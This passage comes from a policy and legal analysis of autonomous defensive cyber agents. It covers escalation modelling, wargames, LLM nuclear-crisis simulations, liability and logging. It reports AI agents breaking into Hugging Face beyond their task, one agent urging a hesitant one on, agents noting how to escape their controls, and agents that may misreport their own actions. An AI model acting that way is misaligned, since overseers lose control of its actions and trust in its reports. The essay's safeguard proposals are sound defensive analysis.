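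Some of these actions are easier to reverse than others. A command like the one for Coreflood stops working when the sender stops repeating it. A deleted file can be restored if somebody kept a copy and can still reach the machine. Even a fully reversible action can do lasting damage. No-IP's customers lost days of service that they could not recover when their hostnames were restored.

### What an improvising agent would lose

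The five clean-ups made small changes that people had planned in advance, and none used code that spread by itself. For Coreflood, Exchange and PlugX, the FBI tested the commands and a court approved a specific operation. The No-IP case suggests that a court order does little good without the other precautions, because the judge approved a filter that could not handle the traffic.

In all of these operations except Exchange, infected computers contacted a server that the authorities controlled, and the authorities responded. Newman notes that only infected computers could successfully communicate with the Emotet servers, which nearly eliminates the problem of picking the wrong machine. The authorities also gained control of command servers through warrants, hosting companies and police in the countries where the servers were located. The successes are therefore good evidence for responding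 to malware that contacts a server the authorities control, but much weaker evidence for sending an agent to break into a server in another country.

Suppose the hospital's agent enters the server and finds an unfamiliar version of the attackers' program. The agent writes a script to remove the program and runs it a few seconds later. Nobody has tested the script, and the official who approved the operation could not have read it. The agent may not know how to undo its effects either. Testing, review and a plan for reversing the change all depend on deciding on the change in advance, so none of them is available when an agent improvises its response.

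Whatever response the agent invents, people can still forbid it to copy itself, confine it to one machine and make it save a copy of any file before deleting it. The agent could also speed up testing by rebuilding the server's software on a machine of its own, trying the script there and reporting the result to an official within minutes. This would improve on human practice, but the test would not show how the script would affect the pharmacy or the ambulance crew.

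A more cautious design would let the agent choose only from commands that people have already tested, and make it stop if the target's software differs from the tested versions. The agent would lose much of the flexibility that makes it useful, but this matters less for malware that sits on thousands of computers for years, as PlugX did, because there is time to prepare a command. Avast and the French police could wait four months. The hospital can't wait that long, but it can block the server in the meantime.

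### Failures that nobody publishes

This record probably makes clean-ups look safer than they are. Governments and companies choose which operations to announce and prefer to announce successes. Intelligence agencies rarely disclose a secret operation that broke a bystander's server. Welchia and No-IP became public because the outages were too large to hide. An operation that damaged 40 small businesses might never become public.

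Even the announced operations reveal little about side effects. The FBI promised the courts that it would not read the contents of victims' computers, which protected privacy but also kept the bureau from seeing most of the damage it might have caused. Owners usually did not know they had malware, so if a computer failed the day after the removal, its owner had no reason to connect the two, especially when notice arrived weeks later.

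A tally of operations, like the one Leonard Bailey gives for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, doesn't show how many computers those operations broke. The American and Japanese programmes are too new to provide that figure.

Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. The FBI could use the notices it sends to owners to ask whether anything stopped working, and an independent body could publish the answers. Officials could also check a random sample of computers with their owners' consent. Until someone collects this evidence, a low number of known accidents is weak support for letting an agent repeat such operations thousands of times.

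## The risk of escalation

An operation that damages a bystander's computer may also provoke the government of the country where it is located. If the hospital's agent wipes the server in state B, state B may respond, and state A may respond in turn. The dispute escalates if the responses become more serious, or if they draw in countries or weapons that had no part in the original attack.

### How a response leads to a larger conflict

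If State B's security staff discovered the agent before it had changed anything, they could not tell whether it was there to copy decryption keys or to shut the server down. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), which examines a possible crisis between the United States and China, describes how a state could mistake spying for preparation for an attack and strike first, with cyber operations or conventional weapons. Analysts worry most about intruders in the networks that control nuclear weapons. An agent might reach such a network by accident if it followed a connection from an ordinary one. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that entangled and complex networks make unintended escalation more likely.

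The agent might also disrupt a government's operation. Suppose state C's spies are using the server to watch someone else while criminals use it to attack the hospital. If the agent wipes the server, state C loses its operation and may conclude that state A attacked it on purpose. Deconfliction under the American programme can catch clashes with other American operations, but foreign governments do not submit their secret operations for checking.

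Attackers may retaliate against the hospital or the security company it hired. The conflict stays between private parties only while the damage is small. If attackers disabled a company that protects 200 hospitals, state A's government would come under pressure to respond, even if it had never approved the original operation.

Finally, two automatic defences can trigger each other. The hospital's agent enters the server, the hosting company's agent detects an intruder and strikes back, and the hospital's agent treats this as a new attack. Both agents are following their instructions, and nobody at either organisation has decided to fight the other. Such encounters are likely to become more common. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army Cyber Institute (2026) expect that defensive agents will soon deploy countermeasures in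 real time, matching the speed of offensive agents. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that current systems lack safeguards to limit escalation between agents.

The chain reaction at the cash machines in 2003 ended after one step because the banks' security software could only disconnect the machines, not counterattack.

### A simple model of an exchange

Let the first response have size 1, and let each later response be k times the one before it. Then:

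size after n more rounds = kⁿ

If each response is k times the size of the last, then after twenty rounds the response is about 1 per cent of its original size when k is 0.8, and about 38 times its original size when k is 1.2.

k can exceed 1 even if nobody wants a bigger conflict. Suppose both sides follow a rule that a response must equal the damage suffered, but each counts 20 per cent more damage than the other meant to cause. Both are trying to be strictly proportionate, and k is 1.2.

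The two sides may also have different multipliers, in which case the exchange grows if the product of the two is above 1. If the hospital's agent always answers with 0.8 times what it received and its opponent answers with 1.3 times, each pair of responses multiplies the size by 1.04, so the exchange slowly grows even though the hospital's agent holds back every time.

Autonomy can lower or raise k. An agent does not get angry, and its operators can tell it to respond with less force than it received. But it may overestimate the damage, or wrongly conclude that its last response failed and try a stronger one.

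Autonomy also allows more rounds to take place before anyone can interrupt. Suppose officials need an hour to notice an exchange and stop it. If human teams take a day to prepare each response, officials can step in before the second one. If two agents respond every three minutes, twenty rounds fit into that hour. With k at 1.2, the responses would by then have grown to 38 times the size of the first. With k at 0.8, the exchange would have almost died out, so speed is dangerous only when the responses are growing.

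The model measures harm on a single scale, although deleting a file and shutting down a power station are different kinds of harm. It keeps k constant, but a government may tolerate four incidents and lose patience at the fifth. It also assumes that other countries cannot join in and that neither side runs out of targets.

The model also leaves out accidents, which can reverse the result. Suppose k is usually 0.8, but in one round in twenty an error makes the response ten times as large as the last. The average multiplier is then 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.26. The system therefore escalates on average, even though a defender could watch many exchanges fade away.

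### How people respond in wargames and surveys

None of the research measures k directly, but several studies have examined whether cyberattacks lead people to escalate, and most have found restraint. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider analysed wargames that the US Naval War College held from 2011 to 2016, with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders as players. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Schneider reports that their use of cyber operations stayed remarkably consistent, although the adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis changed. The players used offensive cyber operations only after conventional strikes had begun, and worried that such operations could raise the risk of nuclear war.

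Other simulations had similar results. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports that players were more likely to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before cyber ones. Authoritarian governments used cyber measures 35 per cent of the time and democracies 18 per cent, so k may depend on who is responding.

In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. Schneider later told The Record that wargame players also respond completely differently to cyber and physical attacks.

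Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed 1,000 adults in each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel, for the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). Respondents advised one of two fictional nuclear-armed states in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis involved a cyber incident and whether respondents could choose a cyber response. They concluded that cyber operations give states an "offramp", a way to harm a rival without using military force.

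The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, objects that this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the studies behind it were not designed to test whether cyber operations calm a crisis. The objection is sound, since a survey can show that people prefer a cyber response to an air strike, but not how the target country would react.

The largest study of cyber operations in a nuclear crisis, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), involved 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. Some teams received a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. For the remaining teams, both or neither was true.

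No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, in which the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces, 9 per cent of teams did, and all of them had the cyber weapon. Among teams that had the weapon and were not vulnerable themselves, the figure was 21 per cent. Vulnerable teams without the weapon tended to hold back because they doubted that their own missiles would work. Overconfidence therefore led to more nuclear use than fear did. About 30 per cent of the teams without a cyber weapon still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

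Some vulnerable teams also planned to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons, so that a cyberattack could not disarm them. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on its control network succeeded, even if no missile had been fired. A state that fears fast cyberattacks may similarly give its defensive agents more freedom, making a later mistake harder to stop.

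The teams wrote plans but never faced an opponent who responded, so the study shows how people intend to act at one point in a crisis, but not whether an exchange would escalate. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to test whether even an extreme case would provoke nuclear use.

A newer game, Tantalus, lets other players respond. Players choose an action, hear any threats against it, and then decide whether to go ahead. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports that, across 394 games with 1,090 players, threats were as likely to stop a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one, but players made them much less often against cyberattacks. Threats can only work this way if there is a pause between choosing an action and carrying it out, and an agent that does both within two seconds doesn't leave enough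 time.

These findings may not hold for a cyberattack that kills people. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Harding and Dickson put American policymakers through a simulated crisis over a deadly attack and found that the policymakers had no coherent framework for thinking about cyber conflict. If ransomware killed patients in the hospital, past restraint would be a poor guide to state A's response.

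### What real operations suggest

The record of real operations is also fairly reassuring. Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) describes them as "pressure relief", meaning limited actions that reduce tension without settling the dispute. In June 2019, for instance, the United States answered Iran's shooting down of an American drone with a cyber operation instead of air strikes. CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found more cyberattacks than before but no all-out Russian cyber campaign against Ukraine or its Western supporters, even in a full-scale war.

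This record covers only operations that became public, most of them by governments that had time to choose a target and consider the reaction. In the Iranian case, a government used a cyber operation in place of an air strike. The hospital's agent would not be replacing a more violent attack, so its operation would add a new source of tension.

Using agents could also remove some causes of human restraint. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, one player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached" by the team. An agent may have no colleagues to object, or its only colleagues may be copies of itself. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, one agent said "GO" and persuaded a hesitant one to continue.

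The risk also grows with the number of operations. Suppose one operation in 10,000 starts a serious crisis. A state that carries out 100 operations a year has about a 1 per cent chance of causing a crisis that year. If agents enable it to carry out 10,000, the chance rises to about 63 per cent, even though each operation is as safe as before.

A separate concern is that people might react differently to a rival that relies on AI. CSIS tested this in early 2023 by running games with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, changing what players knew about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. But people made the decisions in these games, so the results do not show what happens when AI agents respond to each other.

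### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. The best-known early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, eight copies of one model ran eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Each action had a score for how far it escalated the conflict.

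All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant decline over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's average score rose most sharply, from about 10 to 26 in a scenario that began without conflict. That is about 7.5 per cent a day, a rough figure because it depends on the researchers' scoring. Starting with a cyberattack made no consistent difference. Average scores were higher than in the peaceful scenario for GPT-4 and Llama 2 but lower for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

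In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to consider ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that instructions matter a great deal, but the conflict still grew over the 14 days, though more slowly, with either change.

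More recent models reason much better but are still not reliably peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides stated an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had stated. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but in 329 turns none chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

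GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline and won 75 per cent of those with one, largely because it became far more willing to escalate when time was running out. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. Still, the hospital's agent might escalate in the same way if it believed that the decryption keys were about to disappear.

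Payne's simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model knew it was an accident. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and in the other two, accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to all-out war.

The largest test so far, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covered single decisions. Eight models answered 9,514 versions of 151 scenarios, five times each. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats. On average, they did so in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different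 nuclear doctrines.

The models' inconsistency is more worrying for anyone who wants to approve an agent in advance. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An official who saw a mild response in a single test would learn little about how the agent would respond next time.

### From simulations to deployed agents

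None of these studies tested a defensive agent on a real network. The models played national leaders with armies and nuclear weapons, whereas the hospital's agent would control a few tools for entering servers. Simulations can also limit a model's choices artificially. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of prompts, the models did so in 19 per cent of answers about escalation. Most of their alternatives, however, resembled a listed option.

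Models may also behave differently when a decision is presented as a game. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researcher presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A deployed agent might therefore be more cautious than the same model in a simulation, or less cautious if its instructions describe an attack in the neutral language of network maintenance.

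An agent that is only trying to finish a task could start an international incident without ever reasoning about war. The intrusion at Hugging Face exposed this danger, since OpenAI's agents had no rival to defeat or territory to defend. These simulations barely test for it, so a good score in a simulated crisis would not show that an agent was safe to send into state B.

Researchers could test agents in conditions closer to the real task by pitting complete defensive agents against each other on a copied network, with false evidence and occasional accidents. They could then measure how much the agents' responses escalate and how long people take to notice. The results would be much more useful for setting limits than another estimate of how often a model threatens nuclear war.

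### Caps, delays and communication between states

A cap on the size of any response works best if operators base it on the original attack, because a cap based on the latest response grows with the exchange. Suppose each side would otherwise respond with 1.2 times the force last used against it, but the hospital's agent may never exceed the size of the original attack. Its opponent's responses then stay at or below 1.2 times that size, however many rounds follow. One side can therefore stop the growth alone, though it can't end the exchange unless it also limits how many times its agent responds. The cap depends on measuring harm correctly.

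A delay also works if only one side adopts it. If one agent waits an hour before each response and the other takes three minutes, an exchange of twenty responses takes more than ten hours, compared with one hour if both take three minutes. But Payne's results suggest that a countdown could make some models more aggressive. Passing the decision to a person when the hour is up would be safer than having the agent act automatically.

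Governments also need a way to tell each other that a cyber incident was a mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States and Russia agreed in 2013 to use direct lines for cyber incidents. In September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital by accident, the American government could use such a channel to explain before the Chinese government decided how to respond.

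Even a quick telephone call is too slow when agents exchange twenty responses in an hour. Officials who receive a warning need the power to pause their own agents immediately, without first checking whether the warning is true. A pause is easier to justify if the agents can still block attacks at the edge of their own network.

Admitting a mistake is also risky. Interface lists losing control of an operation among the "red flags" that should prompt a firm response, so a government that reports losing control of an agent may give the other side grounds to retaliate. A government could also lie and blame an agent for a deliberate attack. Showing the other side the agent's instructions and logs would make an honest explanation more believable, but could reveal how the agent gets into other people's computers.

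## Who answers when an operation goes wrong

An honest explanation may calm state B's government, but it does not restore the clinic's records. Suppose officials in state A approved removing the attackers' program from the server, but a security company's agent wiped the whole disk. The clinic could blame state A, the official who signed the approval, the company, the developer of the agent's model, or the hospital that asked for help. Its chances against each differ greatly and often depend on the exact wording of the approval.

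### When the operation counts as the state's act

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out whose conduct counts as a state's own. If police officers or soldiers run the agent, the operation is the state's act, because a state is responsible for all its organs. A private company's conduct also counts if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is using that authority at the time. The Commission's commentary gives the example of security firms that guard prisoners under contract. A state can also be responsible for the conduct of a company without such powers if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation, so general funding and support are not enough.

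The US government would find it hard to deny responsibility for its contractors, because the White House memorandum requires them to act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision.

State A cannot escape responsibility by proving that its police broke their orders. When state organs or empowered companies act in an official capacity, their acts count as the state's even if they exceed their authority. Otherwise a government could write careful orders, which the clinic cannot see, and disown anyone who broke them.

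The rule is looser for a company that merely acts on a state's instructions. Under the commentary, the state's responsibility then depends on whether the company's unlawful conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But a state with effective control over the company stays responsible even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

The articles have no category for software. If the agent is a tool, whatever it does is part of the act of the people using it. If lawyers treated it like a person acting on instructions, state A could argue that the agent had exceeded those instructions. Treating it as a tool is better founded, because the articles deal with persons, groups and entities. It also stops a state from reducing its responsibility by giving its software more freedom.

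State A is responsible only if it also breached an obligation to state B, and states disagree about whether deleting data is enough to violate sovereignty. If there was a breach, state A owes full reparation, which means restoring the records if it can and otherwise paying compensation.

### Whether unpredictable software weakens the claim

State A might argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, answers that a state knows unintended effects are possible when it releases the software into connected networks. Stuxnet spread beyond the plant it was built for, which is a foreseeable risk of that kind of program. Marques would also treat harm as foreseeable if it resulted from the predictable behaviour of an agent that a state deployed without adequate testing or supervision.

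Marques applies the same reasoning to manipulation by attackers. Specialists have documented many ways of deceiving AI systems, so a state could not easily argue that such deception was unforeseeable and therefore broke the chain of causation. Only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented method might break it.

The argument is sound, but it depends on how precisely someone must foresee the harm. Suppose an agent has a one in 1,000 chance of destroying the wrong data in each operation. Each accident would surprise its operators, but they should expect about five in 5,000 operations. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm that occurred, and data loss is an obvious risk of letting software delete files.

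Marques writes mainly about the use of force, and wiping a clinic's records would probably not count as one. Foreseeability matters less for a breach of sovereignty, because a state can commit one by accident. Foreseeability would still affect how much state A has to pay, since compensation does not cover very remote consequences. It would probably cover the clinic's lost income, but might not cover the losses of a supplier that went bankrupt because the clinic stopped ordering.

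### Criminal intent when the agent chose the act

American lawyers have argued about criminal liability since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google have since disclosed similar intrusions by their own models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires a defendant to have acted knowingly or intentionally, but nobody at these companies told an agent to enter another network. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, thinks an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", as Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

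Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must be ready to prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that Leonard Bailey would not consider a CFAA charge for these incidents under present law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate that the published reports would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". That substitution changes the legal result because American courts can hold a company criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, but have not extended this rule to software.

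Active defence is easier to prosecute, because somebody meant the agent to break in. Under the CFAA, a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation commits an offence if this causes damage and loss, even if the damage was accidental. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the damage was reckless and could have affected a patient's treatment. So if the hospital sent in an agent without government approval, prosecutors would have to prove that the hospital intended the entry, but not that it intended to wipe the disk.

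The government's contractor could rely on the Act's law enforcement exemption, but no court has decided whether the exemption still applies after a contractor's agent goes beyond what it was approved to do.

Intent is harder to prove if the agent, rather than the hospital, chose the machine. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, distinguishes three cases. If the hospital orders an intrusion, the agent is its instrument. If the hospital gives a vague order such as "get our files back", a court may ask whether a break-in was a foreseeable result. If the agent was supposed to stay inside the hospital's network and left it unexpectedly, prosecutors would struggle to prove intent.

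Earlier incidents make it harder for a company to plead ignorance. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. American courts also recognise wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding facts that would reveal a crime. A hospital that switched off its agent's logs to avoid learning what the agent was doing would risk being found wilfully blind.

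Kajunju's argument is limited because knowing that agents sometimes break into other systems is different from knowing that a particular agent will do so on a particular occasion. A prosecutor could more easily show recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, but the CFAA's recklessness offence still requires an intentional break-in.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change this with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to 葉 (2026) in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable only if they knew that their agent would recklessly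 cause damage. That is a strange way to divide liability for active defence, because the operator chooses the target and usually knows more about it than the developer does.

### Negligence, contracts and protection for contractors

The clinic can claim compensation without proving a crime. In a negligence case, it would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. It could point to an untested command, or to an agent that deleted files without copying them first. But many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and lost data does not always count as damaged property.

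The clinic could also sue under the CFAA, which can cover computers abroad that affect American commerce or communications. A possible effect on medical care is enough to qualify, so the clinic would not have to prove a minimum financial loss. However, the Act rules out claims for negligent design of software, which gives the model's developer a strong defence.

Under a recent Californian law described by Alston & Bird, neither the company nor the developer could avoid civil liability solely because the AI system acted autonomously. The clinic would still have to prove the rest of its case. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal court applied ordinary rules on computer access and provisionally ordered an AI company to keep its shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts, after Amazon had withdrawn permission. A higher court suspended the order during an appeal.

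The developer would also point out that somebody else had loosened the model's safety filters. This argument is good if the company downloaded the model and altered it, but much weaker if the developer sold a version built for breaking into computers. Representative Lori Trahan's bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

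If state B is in the European Union, new rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, so the developer could be liable for a defect even if it was not negligent. Only individuals can claim, and the rules exclude data used professionally, so the clinic would have no claim, although a patient injured by the loss of the records might.

Contracts do little for the clinic, because it has none with the hospital or the security company. Its contract with the hosting company probably limits what the host must pay. The hospital and the security company can agree who bears the cost of mistakes, but that agreement mainly protects each from claims by the other. If the hospital only supplied honest evidence and the government chose the operation, the clinic would have little claim against the hospital.

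Since 1940, the US Supreme Court has protected contractors that do what the government validly authorised. In 2016 it refused that protection to an advertising company accused of sending Navy recruitment messages to people who had not agreed to receive them, against the Navy's instructions. By the same reasoning, a company with approval to remove one program could not expect protection if its agent wiped the disk. If officials had instead approved "disrupting the server", the company could argue that the approval covered wiping the disk.

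The clinic's claim against the company is therefore strongest when the agent disobeyed. If the officials ordered the disk wiped, the company has a good defence, and the clinic would have to claim against the government instead.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers the community. With these claims, the state avoids the question of whether anyone at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

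Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the complaint alleges OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards during testing and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published reports, told affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

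Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that California wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000, so an order to change OpenAI's testing could matter far more.

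The case is at an early stage, and these are still allegations. If Bonta wins, the argument about foreseeability would apply even more strongly to a company that removes a model's safeguards to let it break into servers. But a state attorney general sues to protect the people of that state, so a similar case would be unlikely to compensate a clinic abroad.

### What the clinic could obtain in practice

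The US government would be the most obvious defendant if it had approved the operation, because it can afford to pay. American law allows many negligence claims against the government, but not claims that arise in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to every injury suffered abroad, even when officials caused it from inside the United States. The law also excludes claims against the government for its contractors' negligence. The official who signed the approval is personally protected from most negligence claims for acts within the job, even after spending only five minutes reviewing the file.

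The memorandum does not fill this gap. Its clause denying enforceable rights covers claims against the government and "any other person", which would include the contractor. Presidential orders routinely contain such clauses, and this one does not cancel any rights the clinic already has under other laws.

A case against the contractor could also fail because the evidence is secret. In 2010, a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a company accused of helping the CIA fly prisoners to secret detention sites, because the case might have exposed state secrets. The clinic might not even be able to sue, since nobody has to tell it whose agent wiped the disk.

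The clinic could sue in state B instead. Foreign governments usually have immunity from such claims, but courts disagree about whether it covers remote hacking. An American appeals court rejected a spyware claim against Ethiopia in 2017 because part of the wrong took place abroad, while the English High Court let a similar claim against Saudi Arabia proceed in 2022. A private contractor has less protection. American courts refused to let the Israeli spyware company NSO Group share its government customers' immunity, and a judge found it liable under the CFAA in 2024 for hacking through WhatsApp. A court in state B might treat an American contractor the same way, although the clinic might have to bring another case in the United States to collect the money.

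The clinic's remaining option is its own government, state B, which can demand reparation from state A but may decide that the clinic is not worth a diplomatic dispute. International courts can hear the claim only if both states have accepted their authority. Powerful states do sometimes obtain payment. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States called the bombing a targeting mistake and paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, plus $28 million for the building.

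A small clinic would do better with a scheme that paid it without a lawsuit. The US armed forces can already pay foreigners up to $100,000, and sometimes more, for damage from non-combat activities abroad. Another law lets the attorney general pay up to $50,000 for property damage by the Justice Department's law enforcement officers, but it does not mention contractors. Congress could extend such payments to damage from the new programme and let the government recover the cost from a careless company. The clinic would then need to prove only that the operation caused its loss, but someone would still have to tell it about the operation.

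### Whether autonomy leaves a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are normally responsible for what they can control and foresee. He argued that if nobody could predict or control what a learning machine did, it would be unfair to blame its makers or users, and blaming the machine would make no sense. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007.

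The usual view is that whoever deploys a tool is responsible for what it does. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked, even if the owner didn't intend the tiger to do harm. Nelson did not go as far as calling AI models tigers without locks, but he thought the comparison was a decent way to approach the problem.

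The reply works well for compensation. The law can make an operator pay for harm without deciding that the operator deserves blame, as many legal systems do for dangerous animals and explosives. It can also let the clinic recover its full loss from any one of the responsible parties and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. The agent's autonomy need not prevent either rule, because the operator chose to take the risk and expected to benefit from it.

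It works less well for punishment, because some accidents are nobody's fault, with or without AI. Suppose the official checked the evidence, the company tested its agent thoroughly, and the agent still did something nobody had seen before. Sending the official to prison would be unfair, just like imprisoning a careful surgeon whose patient died.

A more troubling gap appears when the act looks deliberate. A human contractor who knowingly wiped the clinic's records to finish a task faster could go to prison, and the employer might share the guilt. If an agent did the same after writing that the files were outside its task, there might be no guilty person. A legislature could narrow this gap by making it a crime to deploy such an agent without reasonable precautions. Someone would then be responsible for deploying it, even if nobody had chosen to wipe the records.

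For the clinic, though, the main gaps come from government immunity, secrecy and borders, and they would exist even if a human had wiped the disk.

### The records an agent must keep

Every claim depends on evidence, and the people the clinic is accusing would hold most of it. Alston & Bird advise companies to keep records of their agents' permissions, instructions, approvals, tool use and security alerts. An agent that enters other people's computers needs a fuller record.

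| What someone may need to prove | Records needed |
|---|---|
| The state is responsible | Who ran the agent, who approved the operation and what orders they gave |
| The agent exceeded its approval | The exact wording of the approval and a timed list of every command |
| Someone ignored a known risk | Test results, earlier incidents, alerts and any changes to safety filters |
| The agent destroyed the clinic's files | A list of files on the server before and after the operation |
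| An attacker manipulated the agent | The text and messages the agent read before each decision |

The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, but it cannot replace the list of commands, because an agent may misreport what it did. Stan (2026) reports in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August 2026 to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face breach, including notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

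A separate system should write the log, so that the agent cannot edit it. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that changing an old entry breaks the match with every later one. A company that controlled the whole log could still recalculate all the fingerprints, so the system should send the latest one to an outside body every few minutes. The log can also store fingerprints of the clinic's files, to show which files had changed without storing patients' details.

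The outside body should also hold a full copy of the log. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt with the attorney general constructively. Whoever is right, an investigator with an independent copy would not need the company's cooperation.

The clinic also needs to learn about the log in time to use it. It must normally bring a civil claim under the CFAA within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. The clinic would discover its missing records almost at once, so the two years could run out before it learned whose agent had wiped the disk.

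## How approval could be delegated and with what limits

The clinic's chances of compensation and its risk of losing its records both depend heavily on what officials approved. The risk to its records takes a different form under per-operation approval than under advance approval.

An officer who approves a single operation has the facts but may have only minutes to decide. Officials who write a standing rule have time for lawyers to debate its wording and for engineers to test it on 1,000 past incidents to see which machines it would have hit. But those officials don't know the facts of each future operation, such as whether a clinic depends on the targeted machine, and any fault in their rule recurs every time the rule's conditions are met.

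Jensen and Work (2018), in *Cyber Civil-Military Relations*, propose that government departments settle their objections to a set of responses beforehand, so that a more junior official can authorise one when needed. For example, a government could agree in January on how an agent may copy decryption keys from a hijacked server, and a duty officer in June would only have to decide whether a particular server fits those terms. This removes much of the delay but still has a person judge the facts.

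### Earlier American delegation

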